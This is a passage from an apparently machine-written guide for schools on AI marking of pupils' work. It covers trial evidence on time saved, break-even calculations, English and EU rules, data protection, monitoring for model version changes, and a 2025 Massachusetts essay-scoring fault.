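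Marking is a common complaint in other countries too. In the international survey behind the OECD's *TALIS 2024 Insights and Interpretations* (2025), 40% of teachers said that too much marking was a source of stress. But reducing marking may not shorten the working week. Tushara, in *S'pore teachers teach and mark less, but work longer*, reports that teachers in Singapore spent fewer hours marking than in the 2018 survey, but their total working hours rose from 46 to 47.3 a week because other tasks took more time.

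### Trials, polls and one school's mock exams

The strongest evidence that AI saves teachers time comes from two randomised trials of lesson planning. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that tests teaching methods in English schools, paid for both.

In the first trial, the Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, some science teachers of pupils aged 11 to 14 planned lessons using ChatGPT and a short guide, while others planned without generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent 56 minutes a week on planning, 31% less than the 81 minutes the others spent. Experts compared the two groups' lesson materials without knowing which group had made them, and saw no sign that the ChatGPT group's materials were of lower quality.

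The later trial tested Aila, a planning assistant from Oak National Academy, which publishes free lessons for English schools. Teachers of pupils aged 7 to 11 kept weekly diaries for ten weeks in autumn 2025. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, teachers with Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week on planning, compared with 3.3 hours for those without it, a saving of 49 minutes. The comparison group could use other AI tools, so the saving compared with using no AI may be larger.

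In an average week, teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons, yet their planning time was 24% lower. They may have saved Aila for new lessons, which take longest to plan. But the teachers also knew which group they were in and recorded their own time, so part of the difference could come from how they filled in their diaries. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) gives both trials a high security rating. Its *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that teachers in both trials used the AI less as the weeks went by.

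Neither trial measured marking, and a school should not expect the same percentages from a marking tool. A teacher can skim a draft lesson plan and keep what is useful, but checking a mark means reading the pupil's answer, which is a large part of the work the model was supposed to take over.

Polls of teachers are weaker evidence, because they ask people to estimate what AI has done to their work. In June 2026 YouGov questioned 1,033 UK teachers for BETT, an educational technology trade show. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports that half said AI had cut their workload, while one in ten said it had increased it. *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that among teachers who use AI, 35% worked fewer hours, 55% worked the same and 4% worked more. These answers can all be accurate, because a teacher who saves an hour on worksheets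 and spends it on lesson planning may feel less pressed but work the same hours.

American teachers gave similar answers. In a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, 64% of teachers using AI said it gave them more time for what mattered most to them, and 7% said they lost time (described in Utecht, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*). Both polls covered AI in general, so marking may account for little of the time saved. When the OECD surveyed teachers in Spain in 2024, marking was among the least common uses of AI, at 22% (*TALIS 2024 Results*, 2024).

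By contrast, a single school, Wensleydale School in the Yorkshire Dales, has reported that teachers' workload rose when it tried AI marking on mock exams in subjects with long written answers. The increase came from teachers marking the papers as well, according to EdExec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns*, which summarises a BBC report. A careful trial should begin with this double marking, but the result doesn't show how much time the school would save once it trusted the tool.

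Wensleydale's other concern was the price, about 45p for each extended answer. If 120 pupils each wrote six such answers, one round of mocks would cost £324. Running the model probably accounts for little of that, because even the most expensive model in the GCSE benchmark cost only about 12 US cents for a whole paper. A school paying 45p an answer should ask what else the price includes.

The supplier No More Marking states that its recommended mix of AI and human judging cuts teachers' work to 10 to 15 minutes, with a teacher seeing every script twice. If this refers to a class of 30, the teachers would make 30 comparisons of two scripts each and have 20 to 30 seconds for each comparison. That may be enough to choose between two short stories by 8-year-olds, but it is too little time to read two GCSE essays properly. A school should also ask whether the 10 to 15 minutes includes scanning.

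### The break-even sum

A department can work out its own saving:

time saved = manual marking − (review + uploading + set-up + correction).

Suppose a teacher takes 3 minutes to mark a script, or 90 minutes for a class of 30. With a model, the teacher spends 15 minutes uploading the scripts and 20 minutes preparing the mark scheme and prompt, then reviews the model's marks. If the review takes one minute a script and nothing needs correcting, the total is 30 + 15 + 20 = 65 minutes, and the teacher saves 25 minutes. If it takes two minutes a script, the total is 95 minutes, and the teacher loses 5 minutes. The teacher breaks even at 1 minute 50 seconds a script.

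The teacher in this example therefore saves time only by reading much faster than usual or by reading fewer answers, and either choice leaves more errors. In the next table, the 30 scripts are ten-question quizzes, so each answer normally takes 18 seconds to mark. As in the previous section's worked example, the model gets 24 of the 300 marks wrong.

| Review | Review time, minutes | Time saved, minutes | Wrong marks left |
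|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking through, 10 seconds a script | 5 | 50 | About 22 |
| Dual marking a flagged fifth of the answers | 18 | 37 | About 11 |
| Reading every answer with the model's mark visible, 2 minutes a script | 60 | −5 | About 7 |
| Dual marking every answer | 90 | −35 | About 2 |

Dual marking a flagged fifth is the only review in the table that both saves time and removes a good share of the errors. This assumes that the flag picks out 60% of the errors. With the weaker flag from the previous section, which found 39%, the teacher would save the same 37 minutes but about 16 wrong marks would remain. A department that measured only time would see no difference between the two flags, and would prefer clicking through to dual marking with either one.

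Correction can take up much of the time saved. In the Massachusetts study, GPT-5 failed to score just under 18% of the maths answers. At that rate, a teacher would have to mark about 53 of a class's 300 answers by hand. Spending 18 seconds on each of these, instead of six seconds reviewing it, would add nearly 11 minutes and reduce the original saving from 25 minutes to about 14. Newer models may fail less often, but rewriting poor comments and rescanning faint pages also take time.

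Teachers save much more time when several classes use the same task, because they can share one set-up. Typed answers also remove the 15 minutes of uploading. If six classes take the quiz and their teachers dual-mark the fifth of answers that are flagged, each class saves 90 − 18 − 15 = 57 minutes before set-up. After the shared 20-minute set-up, the six classes save 6 × 57 − 20 = 322 minutes in total, or more than five hours.

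The department also has to test the model before relying on it. Testing it on 200 short answers, as described earlier, takes at least 160 minutes of teachers' time, and a second test on fresh answers takes the same again. In the first year, the time saved across the six classes only just makes up for the 320 minutes of testing. In later years they would keep nearly the whole saving, unless a change in the model or the quiz makes another test necessary. A teacher who writes a new task for one class every week could never save enough time to make up for the testing, and would have to use the model without good evidence that it is accurate, which is defensible only if a wrong mark would do very little harm.

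Teachers can save more time on essays because uploading and set-up make up a smaller share of the work. Suppose an essay takes 10 minutes to mark by hand, with 5 minutes for reading and judging and 5 for writing comments. With dual marking, the teacher still reads and judges for 5 minutes, then spends one minute checking the model's comments. Thirty essays would take 215 minutes, including 35 for uploading and set-up, compared with 300 by hand. The teacher saves 85 minutes and still reads every essay. At Wensleydale's price, the class would cost £13.50, or about £9.50 for each hour saved.

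Those figures assume that the model's comments rarely need rewriting. If the teacher had to spend 4 minutes on each one, the saving would become a loss of 5 minutes. English and history teachers, who complain most about marking, therefore have the most to gain from a model that writes good comments, even if its marks are unreliable.

A department can replace most of these assumptions with measurements. Two teachers with similar classes could take turns for four weeks, one marking by hand while the other uses the model, and record all the time they spend scanning, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They should also plant some wrong marks, as described in the previous section, because the time saved by reviewing quickly isn't worthwhile if teachers miss nearly all of them.

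### More feedback for the same hours

A teacher could also use a model to give more feedback in the same working time. With a flagged review, a class quiz takes 53 minutes of the teacher's time, including uploading and set-up, compared with 90 by hand, so nine hours would cover ten quizzes instead of six. Marks could come back the next day, when pupils still remember what they were trying to do, and pupils could get comments on a draft before they finish it, as they do with Singapore's Markly.

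A school that chooses this option needs evidence about learning, because teachers' hours stay the same. Orgill's result on mathematical proofs is encouraging, but proofs are mostly university work. For schools, Morris and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Koenka, which found that students who received comments did better than students who received only grades, by a sizeable margin of nearly a third of a standard deviation. If a teacher only has time to write a number on each script, a model that adds a useful comment might bring some of that benefit.

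However, the meta-analysis compared kinds of feedback, not a teacher's comments with a model's or fast feedback with slow. The effect of grades may also vary between pupils. Morris and colleagues describe a Swedish study of 8,558 children, half of whom received grades as well as comments in Grade 6. The grades seemed to help girls in the long run, especially high attainers, while boys and lower attainers generally did less well. The towns chose whether to give grades, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

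More feedback also takes up lesson time. If pupils spend 15 minutes correcting each quiz, four extra quizzes use an hour of lessons, and that hour has to be more useful than what the class would otherwise have done. Without that time, pupils may not read the extra comments. A department could start by returning the same number of quizzes sooner, which takes no extra lesson time.

### Marking less without AI

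Schools can also save time by changing what teachers write on pupils' work. Morris and colleagues tested FLASH Marking, a method that a school in north-west England had developed. Teachers replace day-to-day grades and long comments with short codes for the skills in the GCSE English criteria. Pupils use the same codes to plan their writing and to assess their own and each other's work.

In the trial, researchers randomly assigned 52 schools to FLASH and 51 to carry on as usual. Their main comparison covers the 218 teachers whose answers they could match across two surveys.

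| Weekly hours of marking and feedback | Before | After 16 to 18 months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLASH schools | 9.0 | 6.0 | −2.9 |
| Other schools | 9.1 | 7.1 | −2.0 |

FLASH teachers cut their marking by about an hour a week more than the other teachers did. They were also more likely to think they did about the right amount of marking (61%, compared with 37% of the others), though 37% of FLASH teachers still thought they did too much.

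The evidence is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. The main comparison includes only 22% of the 990 teachers, partly because the second survey coincided with the start of the pandemic. Based on the spread of their answers, a 95% interval for the one-hour difference runs from about half an hour more marking to two and a half hours less. The true uncertainty is greater, because teachers in the same school tend to give similar answers. The researchers also could not find out whether pupils learned more or less, because the government cancelled the 2020 GCSE exams. Even so, the trial provides a randomised comparison of marking time, which neither of the EEF's AI trials does.

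Teachers could lose the time saved if they keep their old marking habits. One teacher who combined the codes with full written comments said that FLASH had, "if anything", increased the workload. The same could happen with a model if teachers rewrite its comments in their own style.

Whole-class feedback is simpler. The teacher reads all the scripts, notes the common mistakes and goes over them in the next lesson, without writing on each pupil's work. Reading 30 scripts for a minute each and spending 10 minutes on the notes would take 40 minutes, 50 less than full marking. In the break-even example, a teacher who gave each script the same one-minute read saved only 25 minutes with a model, because of the uploading and set-up. Whole-class feedback may therefore be the better choice if a quiz is meant for planning the next lesson. Ordinary software can mark quizzes with multiple-choice or numerical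 answers.

Unlike whole-class feedback, the model gives every pupil an individual mark and comment. These are most useful when pupils have made different mistakes and will have time to correct them. If nearly everyone has made the same mistake, such as writing "lit splint", thirty separate comments are no more useful than one explanation to the whole class.

Teachers could also combine FLASH with a model. The teacher would read each essay and choose the codes, and the model would do the slow work of turning them into a few sentences with examples from the pupil's own writing. But FLASH was meant to make pupils work out for themselves what a code means for their writing, and a finished explanation would remove the need to. A department could let pupils attempt their own corrections from the codes before showing them the model's comments. The high-attaining pupils in the trial who missed having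 detailed comments would be a good group to try this with.

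## Meeting the rules

Part of the fifth claim in the safety case is that the school's use of the model is lawful. Schools in England must obey the law on data protection, copyright and safeguarding, but the government has published only advice on AI marking itself. The difference between law and advice matters here because the review design that saved teachers time in the worked examples does not fit the wording of that advice.

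### What the Department for Education advises

The Department for Education released its first AI training materials for school staff in June 2025. Tes' *DfE sets out how schools can ‘safely’ use AI* (2025) reported that teachers should use AI only for "formative, low-stakes marking", such as classroom quizzes or homework.

The May 2026 revision, the Department for Education's *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), is more cautious about marking and does not name any work as suitable for AI marking. It warns that language models may give inconsistent feedback and points out that marking helps teachers understand their pupils. It says that because teachers use formative tasks to plan what a pupil does next, "using AI to reduce workload here needs careful consideration". The department also lists tasks for which schools should not use AI, starting with "summative judgements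 or predictions about student attainment or progress".

A school can still use a model to mark a homework quiz under this wording, but it should first consider what the teacher will miss by not reading the answers. Whole-class feedback avoids this problem because the teacher reads every script.

The department labels these materials as guidance, and none of them is law. Its toolkit for school leaders quotes its policy paper, which says that "Schools and colleges are free to make their own choices" about AI if they meet their statutory obligations (Department for Education). Those obligations include having regard to *Keeping children safe in education*, the safeguarding guidance. A head teacher who ignored the advice on marking and let a model mark an end-of-year test would not break the law by that alone, but would need a good explanation for parents and governors.

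The toolkit's advice to "always check any AI-generated content before using it" is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In the earlier worked example, dual marking a flagged fifth of the answers left about half as many wrong marks as clicking through them all. But with dual marking, most marks went back to pupils without the teacher reading the answers, while a teacher who clicked through could claim to have checked every mark. Reading every answer properly saved no time.

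The department does not define "check", so carefully reviewing only some of the marks departs from its wording more clearly than carelessly reviewing all of them. A school department that chooses partial review should record its reasons and trial results, and should not tell parents that a teacher has checked every mark. A school that follows the advice exactly will save time mainly on longer work, where the teacher reads everything and the model drafts the comments.

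Suppliers have separate guidance, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), which sets product safety standards. Its key areas include content filtering, monitoring, security, data protection and intellectual property. The January 2026 update added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The department does not list marking accuracy as a key area, so a supplier's statement that its tool meets the standards is not evidence that the tool marks well.

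One of the new standards could affect feedback to pupils. The department wants tools to start with hints or partial steps and give more detail gradually, so that pupils don't rely on the software to think for them. A tool that gives a complete corrected solution after a pupil's first wrong answer may not meet that standard.

### Mock exams, coursework and Ofqual's rule

Ofqual's rule is stricter and applies to the exam boards and other awarding organisations that Ofqual regulates. In September 2023 the regulator wrote to all of them to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains that its regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make the results unfair. It calls this approach precautionary, because qualifications affect what people can go on to do.

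Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) says that students expect trained examiners to mark their papers, and that they can challenge a mark and get a review. A challenge is harder to resolve if nobody can explain how the AI reached the mark.

The first reason depends on an Ofqual rule, and Ofqual has said it may amend its rules. The argument about challenges is also incomplete, because a person could re-mark a disputed script even if AI marked it first. Ofqual says people still need to agree what a review would mean after AI marking. The strongest reason is therefore the lack of evidence for individual qualifications.

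The word "sole" also leaves some doubt about how much human involvement is enough, which the regulator has yet to settle. Williamson writes that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply, which suggests that an exam board could not satisfy the rule by having someone approve the AI's marks. Ofqual is more positive about using AI to check human marking and train new markers. It also distinguishes AI from computer marking that follows fixed rules set by human experts, so ordinary software for marking multiple-choice questions is treated separately.

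The table applies both positions to work that schools set or mark.

| Work | Department for Education's advice | Ofqual's rule on sole marking |
|---|---|---|
| Homework or a class quiz | Possible with careful consideration and a teacher's check | Does not apply |
| Mock exam used to choose revision topics | The same | Does not apply |
| Mock exam used for a predicted grade or a reported grade | AI should not make the judgement | Does not apply |
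| Coursework that counts towards a GCSE | AI should not make the judgement | Applies |

A mock exam does not lead to a qualification, so Ofqual's rule does not cover it. The department's advice depends on how the school uses the result. A model can help a teacher find out that a class needs to revise electrolysis. But if the same marks later go into predicted grades, a teacher has to judge the pupils' work independently, not just add up the model's marks.

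Teachers mark coursework for some GCSEs, and their marks count towards the final grade. Letting a model decide them would conflict with the requirement for human judgement, even though the marking happens in a school. Teachers who want a model's help with coursework should first check the exam board's current instructions.

A pupil who rewrites coursework to follow a model's comments on a draft could break exam board rules without realising it. The Department for Education's module on safe use explains that the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards, requires pupils to submit their own work and acknowledge any use of AI.

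### Sending pupils' work to a supplier

When a teacher uploads a pupil's essay, data protection law covers any information about an identifiable person, and copyright law covers the essay as an original work. The Department for Education stresses that schools need a separate process for each.

Pupils' answers can be personal data even when they contain nothing private. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. It held that a candidate's written answers, and the examiner's comments on them, are the candidate's personal data. It added that the right to correct inaccurate data does not allow candidates to change wrong answers afterwards.

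Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), a school needs one of six lawful bases before it processes personal data. Consent is one, but a state school will often rely on its public task of educating pupils. The Department for Education advises schools to complete a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and how to reduce them, before using a new AI tool. Staff should not enter names, assessment data or information about special educational needs unless the school has established that the tool is safe for this.

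Replacing names with numbers reduces the risk but does not usually make the work anonymous. The school can still match the numbers to pupils, and a story about a parent's illness may identify the writer to anyone who knows the family. Information about special needs requires particular care. A label such as "learning disability" can also make a model's comments worse, which gives teachers a second reason to leave it out of the prompt.

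A school must also check whether the supplier will use pupils' work to train its models. The department suggests looking for terms under which the supplier does not train on the data and its staff do not read the prompts. Free personal accounts often lack these protections, and the school cannot easily monitor or suspend them, so a teacher who pastes homework into one may break the law even if the marks are accurate.

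Pupils normally own the copyright in their work. The department's policy paper forbids schools to let anyone train a generative model on pupils' original work without permission, unless an exception in copyright law applies. Copyright can protect an essay, but a one-word answer such as "oxygen" is probably too slight.

The advice is less clear when the tool does not train on the work. In the toolkit for leaders, the department says schools must get permission before they use an AI application to mark a pupil's work, but the toolkit's example of an infringement is a system that also trains on the work. The toolkit also requires a parent or guardian to give permission for anyone under 18, whereas the policy paper mentions parents only where a pupil is too young to consent.

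The safest course is to ask families for permission once, naming the tool and the purpose. The department suggests including the necessary permissions in the home-school agreement. Permission to use copyright work does not count as consent under data protection law, so the form should keep the two separate.

Some parents may refuse to have their child's work marked by a model. If three pupils in a class of 30 opt out, the teacher in the earlier break-even example has to mark their scripts by hand, at three minutes each instead of one. The saving for the class falls from 25 minutes to about 19.

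### When software makes the decision alone

Data protection law also limits decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent.

A mark on a practice quiz will almost never be that significant. Placing a pupil in a teaching group might be, since a strong pupil who misses the top set probably makes less progress. Rejecting an application to a school or course is a clearer case.

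A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a teacher signs it off. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a school in the EU that fills its top set almost entirely from a model's totals could fall under Article 22, even if a head of department signs the list.

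The UK has since loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health information. A decision counts as solely automated when no person was meaningfully involved in it.

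The Department for Education asks more of schools than the 2025 Act does. Its toolkit for leaders says that AI should never make a decision that could harm a student's outcomes, such as a final mark, without human review. Schools Week's *AI guidance for schools* shows that the department already held this position in June 2025.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. Annex III lists high-risk systems, including those intended to evaluate learning outcomes. The entry includes outcomes that schools use "to steer the learning process", which describes formative assessment. A tool for marking weekly homework can therefore be high-risk, and the Act has no general exception for low stakes.

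Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions. The examples in the table are interpretations, except for checking a teacher's past grading, which the Act's introductory text describes.

| What the system does | Possible example in marking |
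|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting typed answers by question |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Correcting the grammar of comments a teacher has written |
| Detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person reviews it properly | Flagging marks that do not fit a teacher's usual pattern |
| Prepares for an assessment | Translating or indexing answers before a teacher reads them |

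The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, so a tool that assesses each pupil's strengths and weaknesses over a term would probably count.

If teachers see the model's mark before judging the work, it will probably sway their judgement. The supplier then has a weak case for claiming that the tool only prepares for the teacher's decision, even if the teacher can change every mark. The supplier has a stronger case under the third condition if the tool gives its mark only after the teacher has judged the work. A supplier that relies on any exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system.

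For high-risk systems, the supplier must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and make the system record its use automatically. It must also make the system appropriately accurate and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act specifically requires that these people can remain aware of automation bias. Before selling the system, the supplier must assess whether it meets the requirements and register it in an EU database.

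A school that uses a high-risk system has duties of its own:

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- keep the system's automatic records for at least six months, where the school controls them
- tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them
- assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, if it is a public school or a private one that provides a public service

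These duties could be heavy for a school that uses a general chatbot. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A school that formally adopts a chatbot for marking when its developer has not offered it for that purpose might therefore have to produce the technical documentation itself. Buying a tool designed for marking would usually be easier.

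The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that year. The European Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest date for listed uses such as education. Schools and suppliers should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the exact date and any changes to the duties. The Act does not apply to British schools, but it does apply to British suppliers that sell to schools in the EU.

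### Rules in other countries

New Zealand's government is unusually keen on using AI to mark qualifications. RNZ's *Government should match enthusiasm for AI with investment in teachers* (2025) reports that the education minister, Erica Stanford, wants to use AI marking more widely by 2029, when a new certificate replaces level 2 of the NCEA. She said the change would probably need either AI or far more money for the qualifications authority. In the same week, the education ministry told schools offering the NCEA that they must have a policy on the acceptable use of generative AI. But that policy is about whether pupils' work is their own, so it does not settle when a teacher may let a model mark homework.

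| Country | Position | What it means for marking homework |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Schools that assess the NCEA must have a policy on acceptable use of generative AI | The requirement concerns pupils' work, not teachers' marking |
| United States | In July 2025 the federal education department told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI within existing rules, and said that educators should lead its use | No general federal ban; states and districts set most school policy |
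| Singapore | Teachers using the ministry's Markly tool review each suggestion and remain responsible for the feedback | The ministry's own tool supports marking with a teacher's review |
| China | The education ministry's 2025 guidelines bar primary pupils from using open-ended generative tools on their own, and tell teachers not to let AI replace their teaching | Leaving the whole job to a model would be hard to square with the guidelines |

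These positions have different legal force. The New Zealand requirement is a condition for schools that assess the national qualification, whereas the American letter explains how schools may spend money. So a supplier's claim that its tool is "approved" in another country is of little help unless the supplier names the rule and the use it covers.

### What school leaders and unions ask for

School leaders' unions in England have generally welcomed the government's guidance but want more help putting it into practice. Tes quotes Paul Whiteman, general secretary of NAHT, who asked the government to invest in testing and research so that staff have reliable evaluations of AI tools. Pepe Di'Iasio, who leads the Association of School and College Leaders, said that every school needs the right technology and training, and that budgets are extremely tight.

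The request for independent evaluation is well founded, because companies with a commercial interest ran the largest studies of AI marking in English schools. The UK government has so far funded the development of tools, giving 16 companies a total of £1 million to build software for marking and feedback, according to its *AI teacher tools set to break down barriers to opportunity*. It has also invited schools to become "test beds" for educational technology, which could provide some of the evidence Whiteman wants if the results are published in full, including the failures.

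The disagreement is sharper in New Zealand. Claire Amos of the Auckland Secondary Principals Association told RNZ that using AI to mark all student work would be "hugely disempowering" for students and teachers. Amos would rather use AI to support teachers' judgements and help moderate marks between schools, similar to the uses Ofqual favours. The Otago Daily Times' *AI should assist teachers, not replace them* reports a similar warning from a union.

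Amos's objection is strongest for marks that count towards a qualification and weaker for a practice quiz, as long as the teacher still reads enough of the work to know the class. Amos also called the ministry's advice too general to replace proper training. That criticism applies in England too, where teachers have been told to check AI output but not told how many answers to read or whether to judge them before seeing the model's mark.

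### Telling pupils and parents

Schools have to tell families how they use pupils' personal data. The Department for Education's module on safe use says pupils should know when and how generative AI will use their data, what the risks and safeguards are, and what to do if they are unhappy. The explanation should be in language they can understand, so an 11-year-old will need something simpler than a privacy notice written for adults.

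It is less clear whether a teacher must also label each piece of AI-marked work. The department tells staff to be open about AI in feedback, but elsewhere asks them to consider whether they need to acknowledge it. BCS, the professional body for computing in the UK, said teachers would want clarity about how to tell parents where they had used AI, according to Learnopoly's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new advice indicates*.

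One argument against labels is that a teacher who has read the work and agreed the mark is responsible for it, whatever software they used. A label could lead pupils to dismiss good advice, and if every worksheet carries the same label, they will soon stop reading it. Labels might also make teachers less willing to use a tool that helps them return work sooner.

The case for labelling AI marks is stronger when nobody has read the answer, because pupils may be more willing to question a mark if they know that AI gave it. Openness also makes it easier to ask pupils to be honest about their own use of AI. Olivia Raven, an assistant head quoted in the department's materials, recommends telling pupils which tool the teacher used, why, and how the time saved will benefit them.

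No published trial seems to have tested whether labels help pupils find marking errors. A reasonable policy is to explain the system to all families at the start of the year, and to add a note whenever a pupil receives a mark or comment that a teacher has not individually read. If the teacher has judged the work and only used AI to tidy the wording, the general explanation is enough.

The note has to describe the review accurately. "Checked by your teacher" would be false if the teacher had read only 60 of 300 answers. The note for the pondweed quiz could read: "A computer program marked this quiz, and Ms Khan checked some of the answers. The program can give marks for wrong answers and miss right ones. If a mark looks wrong, show her."

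## Monitoring, corrections and complaints after adoption

The fifth claim in the safety case also requires the school to keep monitoring a tool after adopting it. A September trial tests one version of a model on one set of questions and one group of pupils, and any of these can change by Christmas.

| What can change | How it would show |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or adjusts the model | The model marks a stored set of old answers differently |
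| The questions, pupils or scanner change | Old answers get the same marks as before, but new ones contain more errors |
| Teachers check less | The model makes as many errors as before, but teachers correct fewer of them |
| Marks begin to feed reports or teaching groups | Quiz marks turn up in a report, a spreadsheet for setting or a predicted grade |

Statistics don't show whether the marks are being used for a new purpose, so the head of department has to ask once every half-term who has used the quiz marks and for what. If anyone has used them to choose sets, the earlier evidence is not enough for that.

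### When the supplier changes the model

Suppliers replace models quickly. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers of research papers, counts five versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus between February and September 2026. It advises rechecking any score threshold against human decisions for each version.

A new version can be much harsher or more generous than the last. *LLM Judges as Raters* covers 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national exam at the end of secondary school, each marked out of 1,000. Average marks shifted in all five changes of version that it tested:

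| Change of version | Shift in the average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest drop was about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human marks. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between autumn and spring, its year group would have appeared to get much worse at writing. One of the twelve models also became unavailable partway through the study, so a school can't count on keeping the version it tested.

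Adding the missing points back to everybody's mark does not fully fix this. In the Brazilian study, correcting each model's average against 100 human-marked essays reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found the same problem when models scored research proposals. Adjusting the overall scale after a version change corrected the average but hardly any of the changes to individual scores. With one pair of Mistral models, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

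Suppliers may also change a model without announcing it, as Williamson notes. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) provides a little evidence of unexplained change. A model's solutions earned noticeably different scores six weeks apart, although OpenAI had documented no update. This evidence comes from only one problem, which the model was solving rather than marking.

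For large-scale testing, the Center for Assessment (2026) wants scoring systems that always give the same answer the same mark and run in a secure, locally controlled environment. Few classroom tools will meet that standard, but a school can still ask its supplier to name the model version, give notice before changing it and keep the old version running until the school has tested the new one.

The school can also check for itself whether the marking has changed by having the model re-mark the same stored answers every half-term. Casabianca and colleagues recommend this because the answers stay the same, so any change in the marks must come from the marking. In the Brazilian study, re-marking 20 essays reliably detected four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift needed about 100. A department already has 200 answers with settled marks from its first trial, so this check takes almost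 no teacher time. The repeated runs in that trial show how many marks normally vary. If two trial runs differed on 4 answers and the latest run differs on 20, the model's marking has changed.

The stored answers should also be used to test any confidence flag that decides which marks the teacher reads. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, the older gpt-4.1 never changed its confidence labels between runs, but 7.9% of gpt-5's labels changed. An upgrade could therefore make the flag less reliable even if the marks were as accurate as before.

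### Fifty answers every half-term

The department needs to check new answers because stored ones can't show whether this year's pupils write differently. Each half-term, a spreadsheet picks 50 answers at random from everything the model has marked, and a teacher marks them without seeing the model's marks. At 15 seconds an answer, this takes about 13 minutes.

Where the two marks differ, the teacher then rereads the answer against the mark scheme and counts only the model's errors. Skipping this step would cause false alarms. If the model gets 8% of marks wrong and the teacher independently gets 6% wrong, they will disagree on about 13% of one-mark answers.

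Suppose the first trial found an error rate of 8%. The department should expect 4 errors in a sample of 50 answers and stop using the model if it finds 9 or more. If the true rate is still 8%, the chance of finding 9 or more is 1.7% (summing the earlier formula for wrong marks in a quiz), so the department will seldom stop without reason. But if the rate has doubled to 16%, the check will miss the change about 59% of the time, because the sample will contain 8 errors or fewer. Pooling answers from classes that use the same model and prompt makes the check far more sensitive.

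| Answers checked | Errors expected at 8% | Stop at | Chance of stopping if the rate is still 8% | Chance of missing a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 9 | 1.7% | 59% |
| 100 | 8 | 15 | 1.3% | 35% |
| 200 | 16 | 25 | 1.8% | 7% |

Four classes that each check 50 answers and pool the results can detect a doubled error rate within one half-term. A single class needs four half-terms to check as many, and pupils receive the extra wrong marks in the meantime. If a single class finds 7 or 8 errors, it can mark another 50 answers immediately and apply the limit for 100 answers. This lowers the chance of missing a doubled rate from 59% to about 40% and raises the chance of a false alarm from 1.7% to 2.2%.

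The same sample can show whether teachers have stopped checking properly. Six checks a year should turn up about 24 of the model's errors. If teachers dual-mark the fifth of answers that are flagged, they should already have corrected about 13 of these. This assumes that the flag and the teachers perform as well as in the earlier worked example. If teachers have corrected only 4, either the flag or the review isn't working, and planting a few wrong marks among the flagged answers would show which.

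### The Massachusetts essay scores

In 2025 Massachusetts had to correct essay scores on its state test, the MCAS. The test isn't low-stakes, because its results count towards the state's judgement of schools, but the case is unusually well documented and it was a teacher who noticed the fault.

*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, describes how a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell saw that some pupils' scores did not match their essays and told the principal and district leaders in mid-July. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had been scored 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6.

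The state education department (DESE) then found that the fault had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, across 145 districts. Its contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and the department says the problem was resolved in early August. The report also gives an average of one or two affected pupils per district, but the other figures work out at nearly ten essays per district.

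The department described the cause only as a "technical issue". According to the newsletter of ClassCloud, an education technology vendor, Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that pupils had lost points for quoting the passage without quotation marks. If so, the software had been applying a bad rule consistently. However, this account is second-hand and comes from a company with a commercial interest.

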